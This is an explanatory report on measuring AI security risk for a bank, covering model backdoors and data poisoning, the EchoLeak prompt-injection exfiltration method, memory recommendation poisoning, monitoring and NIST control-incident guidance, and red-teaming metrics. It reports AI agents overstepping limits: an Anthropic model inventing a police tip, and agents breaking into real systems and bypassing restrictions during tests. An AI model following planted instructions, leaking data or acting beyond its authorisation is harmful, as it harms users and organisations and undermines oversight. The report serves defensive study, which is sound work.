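A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist forgery. The supplier runs the model file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and publishes the result. The bank runs the same formula on its copy. If the results match, the bank has the file the supplier hashed. But a hash does not show who published it, so an intruder who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash.

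A model signature closes that gap. The supplier keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. It uses the secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and the bank uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file it received. A valid signature proves that somebody holding the supplier's secret key signed exactly this file, but it provides no information about how the model behaves.

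An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by the security vendor TrendAI, describes the AI section of SPDX 3.0, a standard format for these lists. The section includes the model's name, version and authors, its datasets and their origins, and the software it depends on. TrendAI wants to add hashes of the weights, a fine-tuning history and the results of tests for hidden triggers. A bill of materials records what the supplier declared, and the supplier's signature, if there is one, proves that nobody has altered it since, but somebody still has to check that the list is complete and the data is clean.

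The hash, signature and bill of materials don't expose the bank's dishonest contractor, because the few hundred false records were in the fraud data before the bank created any of them. The bill of materials even lists the contractor's dataset correctly. The bank therefore approved a model that had already lost its integrity, although the file's integrity was intact.

The records are still useful against an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the legitimate one. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) raises this threat and recommends hashing and signing the saved versions of a model at each stage of development, so that a swap shows up as a mismatch. The same check would expose Microsoft's edited neurons if the attacker made the edit after signing.

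### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne worry most about subversion, which makes a model serve the attacker, as distinct from sabotage, which makes it worse at its job. Subversion can mean a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions, or a backdoor of the kind described above. They consider the most serious form to be a secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without waiting for a trigger. A scanner that searches for triggers would therefore miss it. They judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to act this way but may gain both in the near future.

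They propose four overlapping defences, and consider all of them underdeveloped:

- Infrastructure security keeps attackers and disloyal staff away from the training systems, through access controls and logs that nobody can alter.
- Data auditing filters out poisoned material and records what data the developers used and where it came from.
- Model auditing tests the finished model's behaviour and examines its weights.
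- AI control assumes the model may be compromised anyway, and monitors and blocks harmful actions while it is in use.

Audits of training data can miss poisoning and backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite work on "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data.

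They think governments and insiders are more likely attackers than criminals, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That is plausible for the general-purpose models they have in mind, but less convincing for a fraud-detection model, where the attacker profits from each payment the backdoor lets through.

### Has anyone done this to a business?

No public source reviewed here confirms that an attacker has backdoored a model that a business relied on for decisions. *Outsourced Intelligence*, an essay on a personal blog, reached the same conclusion about lending and insurance models in early 2026. Microsoft told Help Net Security in November that it had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing method.

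Some sources say such attacks have already happened, but none of their examples identifies a business that was harmed. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code collections that were later used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text let users bypass the model's safety rules. This is the closest case because it involved a widely available model, but it was one researcher's work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. TrendAI lists a 2023 case of backdoored models spreading through trusted channels but doesn't name anyone who used one. It also cites 400 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code, a problem that *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* lists separately from backdoors. Ordinary malware scanning is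 the first defence against such code.

The lack of cases is only weak reassurance. A good backdoor looks like an occasional mistake, and few organisations are checking for one.

### Three possible measures

The defences above suggest some figures that the bank could report. One is the share of its models with a verified origin:

*models with a checked signature and a documented base model ÷ models in use × 100*

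Microsoft recommends comparing every new version of a model with its declared base, the model the supplier started from before adapting it. This is because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an implanted backdoor changes a few by a lot. A bank that does not know the base model cannot make the comparison.

Another is the share of training data with known provenance:

*training records with a documented source ÷ all training records × 100*

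This percentage should be reported alongside the number of untraced records. If the fraud model learned from 2 million payments and the bank can trace 99.9% of them, 2,000 records remain untraced, several times as many as the contractor needed. Souly and colleagues' results are a reason not to be reassured by a small percentage. Records with known provenance can also be poisoned, since the bank knew which records came from the contractor.

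Provenance records help after something goes wrong. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from a harmful piece of AI-written code and, if investigators still have the training data, searches it for the examples that taught the model to write that code. It missed fewer than 3% of the planted files and cost about a third of a dollar per case.

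Both shares measure activity. The nearest thing to a measure of effectiveness is scanner performance, meaning the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, along with the kinds of backdoor and the number of clean models in the test. Even good rates can mislead when backdoors are rare. Suppose a large bank scans 1,000 models, of which one has a backdoor, with a scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

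*(p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

where *p* is the share of models with a backdoor (0.001), *d* the detection rate (0.9) and *f* the false-alarm rate (0.01). On average the scanner flags the bad model 0.9 times and clean models about 10 times. That makes about eleven alarms, of which roughly one in twelve is real.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alarms real. But a scanner's makers would have to test it on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms to show that rate with 95% confidence, and Microsoft's February test included 13 clean models. The bank can reduce the work of investigating alarms by comparing each flagged model with its original weights, but it can do this quickly only for models with a verified origin.

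A clean result is worth something too. In this example it lowers the chance that a given model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. The calculation assumes that the 90% applies to whatever backdoor the attacker used, and the length trigger shows how badly that assumption can fail. (The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the true one.)

### The poisoned fraud model on the board's page

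Suppose the contractor's model goes live in January and, by the end of March, accomplices have put through 50 stolen-card payments using the special merchant reference. Patch cadence stays at 97%, because no CVE describes the fault and no vendor has a fix for it. Antivirus coverage stays at 99%. The model file contains no malicious code, and the server running it is healthy.

Mean time to detect also stays at six hours. Some cardholders will dispute the payments, but every fraud model misses some fraud, so staff will probably record them as ordinary losses and not open a security incident. The average would rise only if someone later traced the losses to the training data and recorded an incident that began months earlier.

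*Outsourced Intelligence* recommends monitoring for drift in a model's decisions, such as a change in its approval rate. That would help against a clumsy attack, but 50 wrong approvals among the quarter's 5 million payments would move the rate by only 0.001 percentage points, far less than a change in customers' shopping habits would. A fraud analyst would be more likely to spot the attack by grouping the disputed payments by merchant reference, because all 50 would fall in the same group.

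## Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads: EchoLeak and recommendation poisoning

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model can follow instructions wherever they appear in its input. The attacker may need only to send the model text, whereas planting a backdoor requires access to the model or its training data. The bank's email assistant, for example, reads mail from anyone who knows an employee's address.

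In 2025 the startup Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, send a company's internal data to an outsider. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

### How one email could get data out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open, then gives the model whatever looks relevant. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim used this search to extract data. The attacker sends an email that covers several ordinary office topics and includes instructions for the model. When the employee later asks about one of those topics, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information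 it has been given into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends that information to the attacker's server.

Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee has to use Copilot but never has to open the email or click on anything. The attacker also wrote in the email that its reader should not mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of its answer.

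Much of the system worked as designed. The search found relevant text, the model followed clear instructions, and the browser loaded an image automatically. The browser also enforced Microsoft's rule that images could come only from approved sites. But one approved site was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere, and the data left through it.

Two safeguards failed. A filter that strips outside links from Copilot's answers missed some ways of writing them, which is an ordinary bug. The failure of Microsoft's prompt injection classifier is harder to fix. The email never mentioned AI and read like a request to a colleague, so a classifier strict enough to stop it might also stop a good deal of legitimate office mail.

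### A repair that no customer installed

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The repair took five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very slow. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

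Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said its customers were unaffected. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) also report no evidence that criminals used the flaw. As far as Aim knew, no setting available to customers' administrators would have prevented the attack.

The flaw became public on 11 June, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry, carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that this tag marks flaws that require no action from customers, and that customers can filter these entries out of the company's update guide. Publishing such flaws is progress, because cloud companies used to keep quiet about them.

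However, it doesn't affect patch cadence, because the bank had nothing to install. As with Cylance, the wait for the vendor's fix doesn't count towards patch cadence either.

### Why prompt injection has no clean cure

Programmers have dealt with a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, using a database command written in a language called SQL with a gap for the name. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name box can change the command and perhaps read the whole database. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command.

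The UK National Cyber Security Centre warns against expecting the same fix to work for AI. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), its technical director for platforms research, David C, points out that a language model has no separate channels for commands and data. The developer's instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the applicant has hidden a request for an interview in the CV, the model receives both requests as text in the same sequence.

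Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give some text priority or by marking the email as data. But David C argues that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can always find another wording.

The post compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". David C concludes that an organisation can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection but should expect some risk to remain. If it cannot accept that risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

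This argument applies to current models and does not rule out a future one that keeps instructions and data apart. Gruss told Goldman that researchers are working on models that make the distinction better. The history of SQL injection is still a reason not to wait for them. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into much of the web without protection, and safer methods became normal only after a decade of breaches.

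### Limiting what the assistant may do

Some researchers accept that the model can be fooled and try to limit the harm that results. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. David C recommends the same approach and passes on a simple version of it, in which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, the bank's assistant should not be able to look up customer accounts while it is reading a stranger's email, because the bank would not give the stranger that access.

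CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, puts this into practice with two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model receives the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A conventional program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action. If a clerk asks the assistant to forward an invoice to the accounts team, text inside the invoice cannot add a step to the plan. The text might still corrupt a piece of data, such as an address, but a rule can stop the program from sending anything to an address that came from the invoice.

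CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents. How much it reduces an agent's usefulness is less clear. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its performance on ordinary tasks comparable to that of an unprotected agent, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a "comparatively modest utility cost" that is likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* acknowledges that its designs prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks.

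Requiring the assistant to plan its steps before it reads untrusted text probably limits open-ended requests most. A planner can write the steps for "Forward this invoice" without reading the invoice, but the steps for "Deal with whatever this customer wants" depend on the customer's email, which is the text that must not choose them. Reddy and Gujral describe a similar trade-off for Copilot. EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, but Copilot would then also have missed useful information, such as a new supplier's message that a delivery will be late.

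These designs are also better at preventing harmful actions than at preventing bad advice. The forged message about a supplier's new account details can succeed if the assistant only summarises it, because a clerk makes the payment. A model with no tools could write the same summary, so the bank would still need the clerk to check the details through a separate channel.

### Companies that plant recommendations

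Bad advice can last beyond one email if the assistant remembers what it has read. Many assistants now store users' preferences and standing instructions, and companies have started trying to insert mentions of themselves into that memory.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported on links that opened AI assistants, found in 60 days of email traffic. Its researchers found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. A typical prompt sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. The button opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of marketing copy. All 31 companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and they could get the code for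 such buttons free.

Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning". Marketers describe it more favourably. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, presents the buttons as shortcuts that let readers summarise a page or save it in their assistant's memory. That description is fair when readers know that the button saves the page to memory and want it to, but Microsoft objects that the buttons hid this.

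The findings show that companies are trying this, but not that it works on customers. Microsoft reported that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the behaviour in Copilot. It gave no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier after clicking such a button is hypothetical.

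A much larger survey of the web suggests that crude attempts mostly fail. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. Of these, 1,521 were meant to promote something or improve its reputation, including 48 that promoted job candidates. When the team had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions, the models followed them in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its original structure. But the search relied on stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would probably have missed a message as discreet as EchoLeak's. The trials also did not involve memory.

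Laboratory tests of memory are more concerning. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed an agent a web page with an image in which a seller asked the agent to remember to rank a particular product first, although that product had the lowest score. They then removed the page and asked for an ordinary ranking in a new session. The agent chose the seller's product in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% when the image had contained no such request.

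In about 56% of the sessions counted in the team's main tests, an agent that had stored an attacker's instruction completed the later task normally, except that it made the attacker's choice. The attacker had some help, since the first task asked the agent to adopt a working convention and the agent sometimes got a second chance to store it. All the cases were synthetic. *MemoryDojo* (2026) also found that a single poisoned item could influence later sessions, though the effect differed substantially between memory systems. So the method can work, but nobody has shown how much business, if any, the 31 companies gained from it.

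### Counting changed decisions

The bank could look for this kind of manipulation with a decision-change rate (the name is not standard). It runs the same cases with and without attacker text and counts the decisions that differ:

*decisions that changed ÷ cases run × 100*

Suppose the email assistant also recommends whether staff should pay or query each emailed payment request. The bank takes 500 past requests for which it knows the right answer and runs the assistant on each one twice, first as it arrived and then with a planted sentence added. If 30 recommendations change, the decision-change rate is 6%.

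The assistant is right on 490 of the 500 untouched requests, an accuracy of 98%. Those requests contain no attacker text, so this figure does not measure how easily a stranger could sway the assistant. If the 30 recommendations that changed were all correct on the untouched requests, accuracy on the altered requests would be 92%, but the bank would learn this only by running the altered requests.

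Thirty changes matter more if they involve the largest payments, so the bank should also weight them by value:

*value of the changed decisions ÷ value of all cases × 100*

If the 500 requests total £1 million and the 30 that changed total £240,000, the weighted rate is 24%. But weighting by payment size treats a genuine £8,000 invoice that staff query for a day the same as a fraudulent £8,000 invoice that they pay, so the bank should separately report the changes that would benefit an attacker.

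Some of the 30 changes may have nothing to do with the planted sentence. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the bank should run the untouched requests twice and count how many recommendations change. If five do, the background rate is 1%, and the planted text accounts for roughly five of the six percentage points. The 2.5% in Wang and colleagues' test served the same purpose. Chance also affects which 500 requests are sampled, so the true rate of change for similar requests could plausibly be about 4% to 8%.

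The largest uncertainty is the attacker's skill. The 6% applies to the sentence the bank's testers wrote. A thief with time to experiment might write a better one, so a low rate could just reflect the testers' lack of skill. To cover attacks through the assistant's memory, the testers would also have to plant the text in one session and ask for the decision in a later one, since an assistant might not follow an instruction when it first reads it but act on it later.

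### Would the bank's figures have moved?

Suppose the bank's email assistant had been Copilot in early 2025, and a thief had found EchoLeak before Microsoft repaired it. Patch cadence would have stayed at 97% and antivirus coverage at 99%. The antivirus software would have had no malicious file to scan, because the attack consisted of text. TechTarget's *What CISOs should know about AI runtime security* notes that traditional web application firewalls cannot detect or block malicious prompts either.

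Mean time to detect would probably have stayed at six hours. The employee would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image, and no mention of the email behind it. The bank's best chance of detecting the attack would have been to log what the assistant read and wrote. David C recommends such logs and notes that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls can be an early warning.

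A planted recommendation is even less likely to affect the average. If an assistant tells a manager that a supplier is the most trusted in its field, and the manager signs a contract, nobody has a reason to open a security incident. The bank could find the instruction by reading the assistant's saved memories, or by searching the bank's email for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source", as Microsoft suggests. Neither check affects any of the three figures unless staff classify what they find as an incident.

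## Incidents that raise no alert: what time to detect leaves out

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, had made up the tip and sent it. The model claimed to remember seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect.

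This time there was no attacker, and Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as explaining that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, but the company added that further analysis might change its view.

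Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police had not known about it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The harm was therefore small, but the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

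Anthropic found the tip while reviewing transcripts, its records of what its models had done. It had started this review on 23 July with its cybersecurity tests, and found that models had broken into real organisations' systems as early as April. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that in September Anthropic disclosed another such case, from January. Anthropic then extended the review to other kinds of test, and published the police tip and several milder cases on 9 October. In one of the milder cases, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page.

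Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring is reliable. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company is fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions, and that its new detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in its tests.

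That result is good for cases Anthropic already knew about, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built over the summer to catch models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The false tip came from a task that was supposed to use the web, so a classifier looking for escapes would probably not have flagged it.

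### An average over the incidents somebody found

Suppose the bank has found 20 security incidents this year, each after six hours, so its mean time to detect is six hours. Its email assistant also sent a customer's file to the wrong firm, and staff discover this 60 days later. The mean becomes

*(20 × 6 + 60 × 24) ÷ 21 = 1,560 ÷ 21 ≈ 74 hours*

The day before the discovery, the dashboard still showed six hours.

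The average is also biased towards quick discoveries. An incident that began ten days before the end of a quarter can appear in that quarter's report only if somebody found it within ten days, so incidents that take longer to find are the most likely to be missing. Medical researchers have a related problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They can correct for it because they know who those patients are and how long each has survived, but the bank can't do the same because it has no list of the incidents it hasn't found.

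Using the median wouldn't help, because the median of the 21 delays is still six hours and wouldn't reflect the 60-day incident even after staff had found it.

A security team can also make its average detection time look worse by doing good work, such as searching old records for incidents it missed. If Anthropic had never gone back through its transcripts, its average would have looked better because it would have left out the cases from January, April and July. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of the detection delays OpenAI has disclosed, one of 22 days and one of ten. A board that sees the average jump from six hours to 74 should ask whether monitoring has got worse or whether the team has started looking for missed incidents.

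If the bank's own assistant had sent the police tip, none of the board's three figures would have changed for 72 days. Mean time to detect might not have changed even then, because staff would first have had to record the tip as a security incident. The Philadelphia police found no unauthorised access to their systems and no compromised data, so many organisations would have classed the tip as a mistake and recorded it elsewhere.

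Even if six hours is an accurate time to detect, it may be too slow for an agent. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, again with no attacker. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive requests to online services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions. At that rate, six hours would have cost about $300,000.

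### Where conventional monitoring looks

On 14 May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and academia to discuss how organisations should handle AI incidents. It published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

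ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported that the participants thought traditional monitoring of networks, endpoints and identities might miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. During the EchoLeak attack, for example, network monitoring would have recorded an image loading from an approved site. Endpoint monitoring, which watches the programs on each machine, would have recorded an ordinary browser, and identity monitoring would have recorded an employee's permitted search.

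Investigating afterwards is difficult because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. If the bank reruns a suspicious email through its assistant and gets a harmless summary, this doesn't show that the first summary was harmless, so the investigators need a record of the original run.

Containment is harder too. Responders usually start by disconnecting the infected machine, but an agent may have access to many tools and online services that this doesn't cut off. Participants wanted responders to be able to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions and credentials. They also asked for "reasoning-layer telemetry", which records activity inside the AI system that conventional tools may miss.

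Model providers and cloud companies hold many of these records, so a customer may need a contract that guarantees access to them after an incident. The records can also contain private information. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that participants saw a tension between protecting that information and keeping prompts and outputs for investigators.

These findings come from presentations and group discussions, so they don't establish how often conventional monitoring misses an AI incident. Craig Porter, a Gartner analyst quoted in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, expects at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions to come from breaches of internal policy, such as oversharing information, or from misguided AI behaviour. His forecast doesn't establish how often monitoring misses incidents either, but if it is even roughly right, a programme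 that starts measuring time to detect only when it suspects an attacker will leave out most of these transactions.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main incident guidance, which was last updated in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). It is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the workshop, makes the same distinction between incidents in which AI is attacked and those in which its use or failure causes harm. The poisoned fraud model would go in Part A and the police tip in Part B.

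The agency may also extend SP 800-92, its logging guide, to cover events in a model's life cycle, the origins of its data and evidence for investigators. A new community of interest will collect lessons from practice. None of this has a deadline, according to MeriTalk. At the workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which real incidents justified new guidance. That was a fair question in May, and some examples emerged over the summer, at least for Part B.

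### What counts as a control incident

Guidance for the companies that train the most capable agents came sooner. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST issued jointly with two other US agencies, NSA and CISA, on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting and recovering from incidents in which an agent does something its operator did not intend. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, which could include the bank.

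The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

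An action caused by prompt injection falls outside this definition because an attacker directed it. Actions caused by a planted backdoor fall outside for the same reason, according to the National Law Review. In a cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, although one event can be both. The distinction helps investigators work out what to repair, because they need to find out how an attacker's instruction got in, but if nobody gave the instruction, they need to look at how the developer trained the agent and what limits the operator set.

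Under this definition, EchoLeak is an ordinary cybersecurity incident and the police tip is probably a control incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders, and any test surely has an implicit rule against lying to the police. But the action must also be "significant", and Anthropic could argue that a message in a spam folder was not.

The definition is less useful for deciding when to start measuring time to detect. Suppose the bank's assistant sends two customers the same false statement, one because of an instruction hidden in an email and the other for no reason anyone can see. The two messages look identical in the outbox, and staff learn which category each belongs to only after investigating. The bank should therefore time each message from when the assistant sent it.

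TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, argues that the practices neglect the organisations affected by agents' unauthorised actions. Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of such actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The article also criticises the exclusion of prompt injection and notes that the monitoring practice covers the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The last point seems the strongest, since those accounts are what a bank can most easily monitor. Excluding prompt injection would matter less if Part A of NIST's revised guidance already existed.

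### Measuring detection and recovery directly

The bank could start with the share of its AI systems' actions that it logs:

*AI actions in the log ÷ AI actions taken × 100*

The share of an agent's actions that its log captures is hard to calculate, because the total includes actions missing from the log. The TechRadar article suggests using the records of the systems the agent acts on, since the agent doesn't write those records. If the customer database shows 40,000 lookups by the agent's account in a month and the agent's own log contains 38,000, the share is 95%, and staff know which 2,000 to investigate.

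Logs also have to last until the victim learns of the incident. According to the article, companies typically keep them for 90 days. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police after 81 days, OpenAI told Australia's government about a breach after 84, and Google took about four months to confirm one that involved its Gemini model. A victim with 90-day logs would have had nine days left to save the evidence in the Philadelphia case and none in the Google case.

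The score can be high even if nobody reads the logs. Anthropic had the transcript of the false tip but took 72 days to find it. The bank should therefore also report how many logged actions a person or an automated monitor has checked.

Another measure deals with the flaw in the average. Testers plant events that staff ought to notice, and count how many they do:

*planted events detected ÷ events planted × 100*

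The testers know how many events there were and when each one began, so a missed event lowers the score. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI similarly tests its monitoring on recorded and simulated incidents. The October practices recommend replaying an incident afterwards to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also suggest canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits. A fake customer record would work as a canary, since no legitimate task should open it.

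Say the bank plants 40 events in a quarter, with these results:

| Planted event | Planted | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's account opens a fake customer record | 20 | 19 |
| Email with a hidden instruction changes a summary | 10 | 4 |
| Testers swap in an altered model | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 26 |

The overall rate is 65%, but it depends on the mix of planted incidents, and testers could raise it by planting more fake records. The separate rates are more informative, and the bank can also use them to estimate how many real incidents it is missing. If staff found four real cases of hidden instructions that quarter and normally detect 40% of them, about 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 occurred. This estimate is rough because, with only ten planted emails, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%, which would put the number of real cases between about 5 and 33. The estimate also assumes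 that real attackers are as easy to catch as the bank's testers. The testers should work where a mistake cannot reach an outsider, since the Philadelphia tip was a by-product of a test.

Once staff detect a problem, they need to stop the agent. Time to revoke access runs from the order to stop until the agent's last credential no longer works. Ending the program is not enough if its access tokens remain valid. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to list each AI system's accounts, keys and delegated permissions before an incident. If staff cancel four of the assistant's five credentials in four minutes but the fifth keeps working for an hour, the bank should report one hour. The average, about 15 minutes, would hide the fact that the assistant still had access for an hour, which is longer than Mandiant's runaway agent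 took to spend its $50,000.

The remaining measure is the time to restore a known-good model, measured from the decision to withdraw the current one until a verified replacement is working. The October practices include rebuilding the model's weights, surrounding software and tool settings from verified baselines, and checking that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting.

For the poisoned fraud model, the bank would first have to work out which version was clean. Staff could reload the approved file in perhaps 40 minutes, but that file contains the backdoor. They would need a version from before the contractor's records arrived, or they would have to remove those records and train a new model, which might take nine days. If the bank's drill only reloaded the latest approved file, it would measure a recovery time of about 40 minutes even though the restored model still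 had the backdoor.

Saul also recommends deciding in advance what an organisation can isolate without breaking its live services. The bank cannot stop checking card payments for nine days, so it would need a fallback, such as an older model or hand-written rules, and an estimate of how much more fraud would get through in the meantime.

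## Testing by attack: what an attack success rate shows

Planted events show whether the bank's staff notice an attack. To learn whether the attack would have worked, testers have to play the attacker, which is called red-teaming. Their main result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. The evasion rate for malware detectors is one version of this measure.

### Building the test

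Suppose the bank wants to know how easily a stranger's email could make its assistant leak a customer's file. The testers first have to decide what to attack. A language model alone only writes text, so they need to test the whole assistant, with the filters, tools and permissions it has in normal use. The model's name isn't enough to specify that system. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers as two products with different safeguards.

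The environment a model runs in can matter even more. VentureBeat reports results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. (A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests.) All 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated software through a graphical interface.

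The testers also need a goal that somebody can check, such as "send any part of this test customer's file to an outside address". "Make the assistant misbehave" is too vague. An easier goal, such as getting the assistant to repeat a planted phrase, would produce a higher success rate that is less useful to the bank.

The attack success rate also depends on how much time and computing power the attacker has, how many attempts they can make and what they know. A tester who has read the filter's documentation and sees the assistant's reply to every email has a large advantage over a thief who sends one message and gets no reply.

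To calculate an attack success rate, testers must determine whether each attempt succeeded. If the goal was to leak a file by email, the bank can check the outbox. If success depends on what an answer means, testers often use another language model to judge it, because there are too many transcripts for people to read. The model's judgments are sometimes wrong, so people should check at least a sample of them.

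### Per attempt and per target

The bank gives its testers 20 tasks, such as leaking a file or getting a fake invoice approved, and 50 attempts at each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed. The rate per attempt is

*successful attempts ÷ attempts made × 100*

which comes to 3%. The rate per target is

*targets broken at least once ÷ targets attacked × 100*
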